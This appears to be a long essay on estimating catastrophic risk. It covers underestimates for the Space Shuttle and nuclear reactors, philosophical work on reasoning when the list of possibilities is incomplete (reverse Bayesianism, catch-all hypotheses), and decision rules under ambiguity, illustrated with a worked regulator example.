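The LHC has run safely for well over a decade, but we can't tell from that whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion. Engineers have also estimated much larger risks for other machines, which then ran long enough to test the estimates.

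On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven, on the Shuttle program's twenty-fifth flight. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Ten years later, in the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA official said the agency's estimate had been 1 in 10,000.

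The managers had better evidence. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought great care might reduce this to 1 in 100, but each Shuttle had two boosters, which would roughly double the risk per flight. Hot gas had also eroded the O-rings on earlier Shuttle flights. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that nobody fully understood the joint.

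Feynman also allowed for surprises in the Shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant at least one surprise per 500 engine flights. A Shuttle had three engines but could survive some failures, so he judged that surprises alone made the risk from the engines at least 1 in 500 per mission, whereas management estimated the engine risk at 1 in 100,000.

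NASA later reconstructed the risk of the early flights, using a detailed computer model and what it had learned from 30 years of flying. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) cites slightly higher figures from a newspaper report, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

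The table compares these estimates. Two of them, made by outside consultants, are described in a longer version of the paper by Benjamin and colleagues. The last column assumes the risk was the same on every flight.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Implied chance of a loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Wiggins, 1982 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% to 2.5% |
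| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | About 1 in 35 | 52% |
| NASA's reconstruction for the first flight | 1 in 12 | 89% |

The reconstructed risk of 1 in 12 may be too high. The Shuttle completed its first 24 flights safely, and at a risk of 1 in 12 per flight it had only about a 12 per cent chance of doing so. The model also drew on what analysts had learned from both Shuttle accidents, so it doesn't show that anyone could have calculated that figure in 1981.

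Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell more after the loss of *Challenger* and after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, when foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the risk rose by about 80 per cent when NASA changed how it applied the foam, to comply with a rule against using Freon.

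### An allowance for what the analysis misses

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a thorough analysis just before the *Challenger* accident, without the lessons of that accident or the later loss of *Columbia*, would have found only about a fifth of the actual risk. Most of the difference came from dangers that engineers knew about but underrated. NASA already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could hit the Shuttle, so a longer list of dangers would not have corrected these underestimates.

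Their work, which NASA funded, proposes that engineers add a margin to the calculated risk of any new system. The table simplifies their guidelines.

| System | Margin, as a multiple of the calculated risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or cycles, with the risk no longer falling | 0 |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | About 1 |
| New, with moderate time pressure and cost or schedule as important as safety | About 2 |
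| New technology, significant time pressure and cost or schedule as important as safety | About 4 |
| Technology far beyond past experience and extreme time pressure | Up to 9 |

For example, if analysts calculate a risk of 1 in 500 for a system in the fourth row, they should add 4 in 500, for a total of 1 in 100.

The margins come from only a few programmes. The total early risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family of rockets, three times for the American Atlas, and almost the same as the known risk for Delta, which reused parts from an older rocket. Nobody had made detailed risk forecasts for the early rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from how failure rates fell over time. The ratios therefore measure how much engineers learned from flying, which is not quite the same as how wrong a forecast would have been.

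### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear industry has made formal risk estimates for over 50 years. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts trace the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to an accident, then combine their probabilities. A common measure is the yearly chance of core damage, meaning damage to a reactor's fuel severe enough to endanger the public if the radioactive material escapes.

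The first full assessment, the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues compare this with three accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, in about 15,000 years of reactor operation worldwide. That is a rate of 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the estimate.

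The observed rate depends on what counts as an accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists published figures from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. Some researchers count Fukushima as one accident, and others count it as three because three reactors melted. One count, which also includes early and experimental reactors, reaches 11 accidents.

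Luck could explain part of the gap. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4 per cent. The study was also about American plants, which had one such accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the same rate, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 17 per cent, so the American record alone is weak evidence against the estimate.

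The study had not considered the poor control-room instruments that contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators' actions at Chernobyl were outside the scope of risk analyses at the time. The study also examined a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant only superficially, and analysts later developed detailed models of fires. A later French study found that core damage could be about as likely when a reactor was shut down or running at low power as when it was at full power.

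Defenders of the industry's methods reply that the old record doesn't describe today's plants. Siu and colleagues argue that worldwide averages combine very different reactors as if they were identical and don't account for the changes that followed each accident. Recent assessments put the annual risk at about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 for American plants, and at 1 in 25 million to 1 in 500,000 for new designs.

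This is a good reason not to apply the worldwide average to a particular modern plant. It is a weaker defence of the assessments themselves, because several of those changes corrected problems that earlier analysts had missed. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that analysts typically don't put a number on "unknown unknowns".

The risk figures for new designs are low enough for the model-error formula to matter. Suppose an assessment puts the yearly risk at 1 in 25 million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that it missed something important, in which case the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. The possible omission adds 1 in a million to the yearly risk, 25 times the published figure.

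### How far off the estimates were

The Shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, or about once in 68 flights. Management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of about 1,500, and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of about 1.5. The Shuttle and reactor comparisons suggest that careful analyses of new and complex systems are off by a factor of about four to ten. The errors seem to have been smaller for systems built from proven parts.

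Some estimates were too high. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes an Apollo-era forecast that proved far too pessimistic and helped turn NASA against numerical risk analysis. Siu and colleagues report that early reactor assessments, which relied on expert judgement, overestimated how often events that can start an accident would occur. Reactors and the Shuttle are also well known partly because of their accidents, so using them as examples may exaggerate how often analysts are too optimistic. The rocket data, which cover 19 launch systems, are less open to this criticism. About 28 per cent of the first few launches failed, compared with a long-term average of 7 per cent.

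All of these comparisons concern risks large enough to produce accidents within a few decades. They support multiplying a careful risk estimate for a new technology by perhaps two to ten. They can't show whether an estimate of one in a billion is too low by a factor of ten or a thousand, because no machine has run long enough to test an estimate that small.

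## Probability when the list of possibilities can grow

An engineer who multiplies a calculated risk to allow for surprises is going beyond ordinary probability theory, which starts from a complete list of possibilities. For example, a doctor investigating an illness in a village might think the cause is either contaminated water (60 per cent) or a virus (40 per cent). These figures add up to 100 per cent, so she has given every other cause a probability of zero.

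Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, the doctor's new probability for each cause should equal her old probability for it given what she has learned. This moves probability between the causes on her list but never gives any to a cause that isn't there. If the villagers are suffering from a poisonous fungus in their grain, which isn't on her list, no test result can raise its probability above zero. If tests rule out both water and a virus, the only causes on her list, she would have to divide by zero to apply the rule.

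The American statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the theory its classic form, knew that it had limits. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth. The cook needs to consider only two possibilities, that the sixth egg is good or that it is rotten. But Savage thought it ridiculous to apply the theory to a whole life, because a person would have to choose a single plan after considering every way the world might turn out. He thought even planning a picnic was too complex. He therefore confined the theory to "small worlds", simple enough for someone to consider all the relevant possibilities in advance, and admitted that he had no exact rule for choosing one.

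We can't list everything that might happen in the next century. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give a milder example of this problem, in which a conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that eats an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it will also eat native plants. She can use standard decision theory to check that her probabilities are consistent, but not to check whether she has left out a possibility.

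### What does "something else" predict?

The simplest fix is to add a catch-all possibility that covers everything not on the list, as the philosopher Abner Shimony recommended in 1970. People usually give it too little probability, but even someone who avoids this mistake will have trouble updating their probabilities when new evidence arrives.

Suppose the doctor reserves 10 per cent for a catch-all, "something else", which leaves 54 per cent for water and 36 per cent for a virus. She then finds that families with their own wells are falling ill as often as everyone else. She thinks this had a 10 per cent chance if the shared water supply was to blame, and a 30 per cent chance if a virus was. To update the catch-all, she also needs the chance of this finding if the cause was something else, but she doesn't know what that something is. The catch-all falls to zero if she puts that chance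 at zero, and rises to 38 per cent if she puts it at 100 per cent.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that nobody could supply this missing figure without predicting the future of science. He suggested comparing only the named hypotheses, because the unknown figure then cancels out. In the example, a virus is twice as likely as water, whatever the figure for "something else" is. That may be enough to choose between two treatments, but not to estimate a total risk.

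Strange evidence makes the problem worse. If the doctor's finding had been a hundred times less likely under both named causes, the probability of the catch-all could have ended up anywhere from zero to 98 per cent. The low ozone readings over Antarctica, for example, should have made people take an unknown mechanism more seriously, but they also made a faulty instrument more likely, and no formula could determine how to divide the probability between the two.

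The English economist G. L. S. Shackle, who called the catch-all the "residual hypothesis", concluded that probability was the wrong tool. Probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so someone who knows that her list is incomplete can't share them out properly. Shackle proposed measuring "potential surprise" instead, which is how surprised a person would be if something happened. Several rival outcomes can all have zero potential surprise, and adding a new one doesn't change the values of the others. But someone who would be equally unsurprised by a flood or a drought can't say which is more likely, or work out an expected loss.

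Steele and Stefánsson doubt whether a catch-all covering everything else makes sense. It would have to mean all possibilities minus the listed ones, and the doctor can't survey all possibilities. They accept a more modest "subjective catch-all", which stands for a broad class of things a person suspects she has left out. The doctor can understand "some other poison or infection" without knowing everything it might include.

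### Why standard models have no room for unawareness

Economists usually model knowledge with a list of "states", each a complete description of one way the world might be. They represent a statement by the set of states in which it is true, and specify what a person knows in each state. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that such a model can't represent unawareness in any interesting way.

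One of their examples comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who was planning a house and didn't foresee that city regulations might stop him from putting the driveway where he wanted it. Dekel and colleagues make three assumptions about someone in his position:

- He doesn't know that the regulation applies, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
- He can't know that he is unaware of this particular regulation, although he may know that he is unaware of something.
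- He is unaware of his own unawareness of it.

They then add the common assumption that a person knows whatever is true in every state, such as "it will rain or it won't". Together, these assumptions lead to a contradiction. Let S be the statement "Hart doesn't know that he is unaware of the regulation". Hart is unaware of his own unawareness, so he doesn't know S. But nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing, so S is true in every state, and by the added assumption Hart does know S. The contradiction can be avoided only if Hart was never unaware of the regulation.

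Weakening the assumption about knowledge hardly helps. If people need to know only the obvious truths about things they are aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains", then a person who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

The problem comes from two features of the standard models. Each state specifies whether every statement is true or false, including statements the person has never thought of. The models also treat statements as the same if they are true in the same states, so they don't distinguish S from "it will rain or it won't". Dekel and colleagues suggest allowing states that describe the world as the person sees it, in which statements about the regulation are neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) presents a more general model in which several people can be unaware of different things.

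These models still depend on someone who knows more than the person being modelled, so they are better at describing unawareness than at measuring how much risk that person is unaware of.

### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose the doctor has no catch-all and a colleague then mentions the grain fungus. This is awareness growth, since she is now considering a possibility that she had not considered before. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such cases, under which the ratios between the old probabilities stay fixed:

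P₊(A) ÷ P₊(B) = P(A) ÷ P(B),

where P is the probability before the person notices the new possibility and P₊ is the probability afterwards.

If the doctor gives the fungus a probability of 10 per cent, she has 90 per cent left for the other causes. Water falls from 60 to 54 per cent and a virus from 40 to 36, so the ratio between them is still 3 to 2. If tests later find no fungus in the grain, conditionalisation returns them to 60 and 40. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because adding the fungus reverses this ordinary Bayesian update.

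Reverse Bayesianism is attractive because thinking of a fungus seems to provide no evidence about whether water or a virus is the better explanation. It also suits a safety board that keeps discovering new causes of accidents. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers someone who samples objects without knowing what kinds exist. Under reverse Bayesianism, finding a new kind doesn't change the relative likelihoods of the kinds she has already seen.

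But Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and they add an assumption to narrow the choice. Under reverse Bayesianism alone, the doctor could equally well give the fungus 50 per cent, water 30 and a virus 20.

This gap matters a great deal for estimates of catastrophe. Suppose an analyst gives the listed dangers a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, then thinks of a new danger and gives it 1 per cent. Reverse Bayesianism reduces the old 6 per cent to 5.94, for a total of 6.94. The old figure barely changes, so the size of the increase depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent, which the rule does not supply.

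### When noticing something should change the ratios

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, but he sees her enter his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being good friends. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he hadn't considered. An affair now seems less likely compared with friendship, so the ratio of the two probabilities has changed, though he has done nothing irrational.

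The ratio changes because a surprise party fits friendship better than an affair. Something similar happens when people discover a new way for a known danger to cause a catastrophe. The imaginary planner of 1960 put the chance that nuclear war would destroy civilisation at 1 per cent. Suppose she also gave a plague 1 per cent. Once she learns about the smoke, her figure for war should rise to 3 per cent, but she has no reason to change her figure for plague. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the two figures equal, so it is a poor guide to surprises like nuclear winter, the Castle Bravo yield and the ozone hole, which all came from new mechanisms within dangers people had already listed.

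Even dividing up the existing possibilities can change the ratios between their probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who expects the local cinema to show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She then realises that the language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and will choose something easy, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely to her than before.

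The philosopher Anna Mahtani found another difficulty. A guest hears singing from the shower and thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or the one tenant she knows of, Bob. It then occurs to her that there may be a second tenant. If Bob and the landlord remain equally likely, "a tenant is singing" must become more likely than "the landlord is singing". But those two statements were equally likely before, so the rule can't hold for both pairs. Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's cases in *Awareness revision and belief extension* by separating revising the list of possibilities from extending one's beliefs to the new list. He argues that a rule for the second needs a theory of the first.

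Defenders of the rule could say that the old statements change their meaning when awareness grows, so that "they are having an affair" is no longer the same claim once a surprise party is possible. Steele and Stefánsson think this would save the rule but remove most of its interest. Defenders could also reply that the filmgoer should have expected something easy all along and is only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have made the inference until she realised that language was one way a film could be easy.

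A more promising defence divides the change into two steps: the ratios stay fixed when the person notices the new possibility, and then ordinary learning changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) models a person's later beliefs as the result of both steps, so she can follow the rule even if her final ratios differ from the original ones. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, because the learning would be odd and spontaneous.

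That objection works best when people think of a possibility on their own. When someone else suggests it, the disclosure may provide information as well as expand awareness, as *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) notes. The doctor's colleague may have mentioned the fungus because she had seen similar cases. A planner who learned about nuclear winter from atmospheric chemists would also get their calculations.

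A person may also have doubts about her original probabilities. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) describes someone who considers several sets of probabilities and uses the one she trusts most. She applies reverse Bayesianism to every set, but noticing a new possibility can change which set she trusts most. Her ratios may then change abruptly, even though she followed the rule.

These defences show that reverse Bayesianism could describe part of what happens when awareness grows, but they don't make it safe to keep the final ratios unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the ratio between two old possibilities stays fixed when the new one is irrelevant to comparing them. An analyst can check for that irrelevance whenever she adds a danger to her list.

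### Expecting to be surprised

People can reasonably expect to have new ideas without knowing what those ideas will be. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that this expectation is most reasonable in situations that are new or unusually complex, especially if similar situations have surprised people before. Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown.

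A policymaker might favour geoengineering after considering every outcome she can describe, but still reject it because of the outcomes she can't. Karni and Vierø (2016) show how to represent her as having beliefs about discovering unknown consequences and assigning a value to them. On Steele and Stefánsson's reading, that value reflects how much she likes surprises in general. They think she can do better by looking at how earlier technologies turned out. If their unforeseen effects were mostly bad, she has some reason to expect the same from geoengineering.

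Under the principle that Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Reflection, a person who expects only her awareness to change should now hold the probability she expects, on average, to hold later. Suppose an analyst puts the risk of a catastrophe at 6 per cent, but thinks that after a year spent looking for overlooked dangers she is equally likely to put it at 6 or 10 per cent. Her estimate should already be 8 per cent. Otherwise, a bookmaker could use the difference to make a Dutch book against her, a set of bets that guarantees she loses money.

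Someone can expect her probabilities to stay the same on average even if she is certain that the ratios between them will change. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a person who gives sunny weather 40 per cent, cloudy weather 40 per cent and something else 20 per cent. She expects that, once she has identified the "something else", she will give sunny weather 60 per cent and cloudy weather 20 per cent, or the reverse, with equal chances. Her expected probability for each is still 40 per cent, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection, but she knows that she will break reverse Bayesianism because the two will no longer be equally likely.

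The principle applies only if the analyst has reason to trust her future judgement. Steele and Stefánsson exclude changes caused by "epistemic interferences", such as mind-altering drugs, and the unpacking effect is arguably another. If her estimate rises whenever someone names more causes, she should raise it in advance only by the part of the later rise that would reflect real discoveries. She may find it hard to tell how large that part is.

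The problem is harder for people trying to judge the effects of their actions on the entire future. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) defines an "unawareness-inclusive expected value" for people who want to do the most good for everyone. It takes account of outcomes they haven't thought of, but he argues that they can't use it to compare strategies because their judgements about those outcomes are too imprecise.

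Suppose a policy's known benefits are worth 1 unit and its unknown effects could be worth anything from −100 to +100. The total lies between −99 and +101, so nobody can say whether the policy is good or bad. If the unknown effects lay between −0.2 and +0.2, the policy would clearly be good. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, concludes that impartial altruism can't justify preferring any action to any other, although other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

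*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that no clear line separates problems someone understands well enough to trust her best guess from problems she understands too poorly. That is a good reason to doubt that DiGiovanni's argument covers every decision, but some cases are still clearly on one side or the other. Solar geoengineering can at least be compared with earlier technologies, while nobody has a record of how actions turn out over millions of years. The argument therefore raises doubts about whether people can know that preventing a catastrophe this century would make the whole future better, but it doesn't show that they can't estimate the chance of one.

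People can prepare for surprises without settling that question. Steele and Stefánsson describe work by the economist Evan Piermont on people who would pay to postpone a decision, even though they could already plan for every possibility they can think of. Their willingness to pay suggests they expect to think of something new. A government could act on the same expectation by testing solar geoengineering on a small scale and keeping the ability to stop. But the planet would keep warming in the meantime, and a small test won't reveal side effects that appear only at a global scale.

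## Rules for choosing when probabilities are missing

A government deciding whether to test solar geoengineering knows its list of dangers is incomplete and doesn't trust the probabilities it has. The standard advice is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and taking the option with the highest total. Decision theorists have proposed other rules for people who can't settle on a single probability, and these rules often lead to different choices.

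### Ellsberg's urn

The classic argument for other rules comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In his example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you can win $100 by betting correctly on its colour.

| | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|
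| Choice 1 | Win if red | Win if black |
| Choice 2 | Win if red or yellow | Win if black or yellow |

Many people pick red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, but no single probability *b* of drawing black fits both preferences. Red has a 1/3 chance of winning, so preferring it implies that *b* is below 1/3. In the second choice, "red or yellow" has a 1 − *b* chance of winning and "black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that *b* is above 1/3.

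This pattern violates Savage's axioms of rational choice. In each choice, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet you take, so yellow shouldn't affect your preference. Ellsberg thought many reasonable people don't want to follow the axioms here, and that their choices are deliberate and orderly. They apparently dislike ambiguity and prefer bets whose odds they know.

Howard Raiffa, another American decision theorist, replied in the same year with an example in which a fair coin decides which bet you get. In package A, heads gives you the bet on red and tails the bet on "black or yellow", the two popular bets. In package B, heads gives you the bet on black and tails the bet on "red or yellow". If you prefer each bet in A to the corresponding bet in B, it seems you should prefer A. But whatever colour the ball is, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give an even chance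 of $100.

Ellsberg's defenders can answer that the ambiguity in two bets may cancel out when they are combined. A bet on black wins exactly when a bet on "red or yellow" loses, so a mixture of the two has known odds even though neither bet does. On this view, you can be indifferent between the packages and still prefer each part of A.

The urn is an easier problem than an unforeseen catastrophe because everyone knows the ball will be red, black or yellow, and only the probabilities are in doubt.

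### Three options and an unlisted danger

Suppose a regulator is considering a new technology. It may be harmless, cause a hazard she knows about, or cause a catastrophe she hasn't foreseen. The numbers are invented and measure how good or bad each outcome is.

| Option | Harmless | Known hazard | Unlisted catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 40 | −1,000 |
| Proceed with limits | 70 | 50 | −200 |
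| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She puts the known hazard at 10 per cent. For the unlisted catastrophe, she will say only that the chance, *p*, is between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The expected values are

proceed: 100(0.9 − *p*) + 40(0.1) − 1,000*p* = 94 − 1,100*p*

limits: 70(0.9 − *p*) + 50(0.1) − 200*p* = 68 − 270*p*

halt: 0.

"Proceed" is best when *p* is below about 3.1 per cent, and "limits" is best between there and 25 per cent. "Halt" would be best only above 25 per cent, which is outside her range. Her choice therefore depends on whether *p* is above or below 3.1 per cent, and she can't say which it is. The published guesses for unforeseen existential risks measure something different, but they also fall on either side of that point, at 0.1 per cent and Ord's 1 in 30 (about 3.3 per cent).

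The next table gives the score of each option under several rules.

| Rule | Proceed | Limits | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, *p* = 0.1% | 92.9 | 67.7 | 0 | Proceed |
| Expected utility, *p* = 5% | 39 | 54.5 | 0 | Limits |
| Worst expected value over the range | −16 | 41 | 0 | Limits |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −1,000 | −200 | 0 | Halt |
| Minimax regret (largest regret, lower is better) | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | Halt |
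| Robust satisficing (share of the range with an expected value of at least 40) | 49% | 100% | 0% | Limits |

### The case for a single probability

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) quotes the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy, which is to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". One reason to follow it is that people who refuse to name a probability still make a judgement about it when they choose. If the regulator is maximising expected value, choosing "limits" over "proceed" commits her to a chance of catastrophe of at least 3.1 per cent, and stating that figure lets other people challenge it. A single probability also uses whatever she knows, whereas a rule based only on the worst outcome would require her to halt even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion.

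She has no clear way to choose a value for *p*. If she treats every value between 0.1 and 10 per cent as equally likely, her average is about 5 per cent and she should choose "limits". If she instead spreads her belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that *p* is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 per cent as between 1 and 10, her average is about 2.1 per cent and she should proceed. Both assumptions look reasonable, and her evidence doesn't favour either.

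Mogensen and Thorstad identify a related worry behind much research on deep uncertainty, that a policy that is best on someone's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities the evidence also allows. In the example, "proceed" has an expected value of −16 at the top of the range. Broome's side can reply that the average already accounts for this. Choosing "limits" when *p* is really 0.1 per cent loses about 25 points, choosing "proceed" when it is really 10 per cent loses 57, and a weighted average includes both losses.

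Savage went further, arguing that someone who is unsure which probability is right, but can say how likely each candidate is, already has a single probability, namely the weighted average of the candidates. The philosopher James Joyce, by contrast, thinks that even an ideal reasoner should hold an imprecise opinion when evidence is incomplete. On his view, there is no single right number for the regulator to find, so giving a range isn't a failure.

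That may describe her beliefs better, but she still needs a way to choose. A permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range, so it allows both "proceed" and "limits". The strictest rule allows only an option that is best under every probability in the range, so here it allows no option.

### Preparing for the worst

A more decisive rule is to compare the options at their worst. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler represent a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. The person calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution and chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. The regulator's two candidates both have their lowest expected utility when *p* is 10 per cent, so she chooses "limits", whose figure of 41 is the higher of the two.

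The rule also explains the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn. The chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to 2/3, so the worst-case chance of winning is zero for a bet on black and 1/3 for a bet on red. It is 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Raiffa's packages both give a chance of exactly one half. In Savage's theory, mixing two options with the same third option must never change which of them you prefer. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has no ambiguity, which allows ambiguous bets to offset each other.

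The rule is attractive because it guarantees a minimum expected value. If the true chance lies anywhere in the regulator's range, the expected value of "limits" is at least 41. But this minimum depends on the upper limit of the range, which is the hardest part for her to defend. If she raised that limit from 10 to 30 per cent, the minimum would fall to −13 and the rule would favour halting. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules give extreme probabilities too much influence and ignore how an option performs in between. A variant named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values, but it still ignores everything between them. In the example, it favours "limits" if she puts more than about 31 per cent of the weight on the worst.

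The rule can also make you prefer not to receive free information. Suppose you have chosen "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" and are about to learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, your bet wins only on black and the other only on red. The chance of black could then be anything from zero to 2/3, while the chance of red is at least 1/3, so under the rule you would switch to the other bet. You knew in advance that you would abandon your original choice if the ball wasn't yellow. Defenders of the rule can reply that a sensible person would foresee this and commit to a plan, but governments find it hard to commit for decades.

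Maximin uses no probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that option is "Halt", because halting cannot lead to anything worse than zero. The rule is sensible if she knows nothing about the odds and the guaranteed outcome is satisfactory, but it requires her to give up any benefit, however large, to avoid the slightest chance of a worse result.

Minimax regret also uses no probabilities. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best option's result in the same circumstances. If the technology is harmless, the regulator's regret for "halt" is 100 points. If the unlisted catastrophe occurs, her regret is 200 for "limits" and 1,000 for "proceed". She chooses "halt" because its largest regret, 100, is the smallest of the three.

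Adding an option that nobody would choose can change this answer. Suppose the regulator could also rush the technology out, which yields 300 if it is harmless, 40 with the known hazard and −5,000 with the catastrophe. The largest regret from "halt" rises to 300, because she would have missed the 300, while the largest regret from "limits" rises only to 230, so she switches from "halt" to "limits". Lempert and colleagues, in their RAND study of long-term planning, defended using regret on the ground that leaders want strategies that won't look foolish afterwards. Leaders do want that, but whether a choice looks foolish afterwards is a poor measure of whether it was a bad one, because of hindsight bias.

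### Good enough across many futures

Robust decision making is a method for seeking an option that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures. Researchers at RAND developed it around 2000. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how David Robalino and Robert Lempert used it to compare three climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and both together.

Robalino and Lempert first built a model of an economy in which different people make their own decisions about energy. They gave each uncertain quantity a plausible range. They could not test every combination, so they used a search program to pick 1,611 representative ones, and they identified the five quantities that mattered most. They then measured each policy's regret in each simulated future. Finally, they looked for futures in which their recommendation failed. An analyst can use such futures to design a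 better policy and then repeat the process.

The result was a map of the conditions under which each policy did well. The tax and subsidy together could work better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the new technologies became cheaper at scale or people learned about them by using them. A government could use the map without first agreeing on how likely those conditions were.

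Repeating the analysis can also bring out possibilities that nobody had considered. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of planners who think of a new configuration while testing flood walls. But simulations vary only the quantities that somebody put into the model. For example, a computer in 1960 could have tested plans for nuclear war against a million combinations of warheads and winds without including the effects of smoke in any of them.

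Planners who use robust satisficing set a standard for a satisfactory result and choose the option that meets it across the widest range of possibilities. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend this over maximising utility when probabilities are unknown or imprecise, because the apparent precision of maximising may be self-deceptive. If the regulator regards an expected value of 40 as good enough, "limits" qualifies over her whole range of *p*, "proceed" qualifies only when *p* is below 4.9 per cent, and "halt" never qualifies.

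The regulator's choice depends on her standard. If she sets an ambitious standard of 70, "limits" never meets it, while "proceed" does when *p* is below 2.2 per cent, so she would choose "proceed" and accept a catastrophic risk for a good chance of a large benefit. If she sets a standard of zero, "limits" and "halt" both meet it throughout the range, and she would need a further reason to prefer "limits", such as its higher expected value at every point in that range.

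Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the rule brings back the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that an option does well over "more" of the range, someone has to measure the range. For example, an older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, picks the option that is best over the largest share of the possible probabilities, and that share depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale, "limits" is best over 69 per cent of the regulator's range, but on a scale where each factor of ten takes up the same space, "proceed" is best over 75 per cent. Choosing a scale is the same arbitrary choice that she faced when she tried to settle on a single probability.

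They suggest a possible answer. If Joyce is right that no probability in the range is correct, then the measure isn't a probability of being correct. They are unsure how persuasive this is. It doesn't help analysts who count possible futures instead of possible probabilities, as Robalino and Lempert did, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

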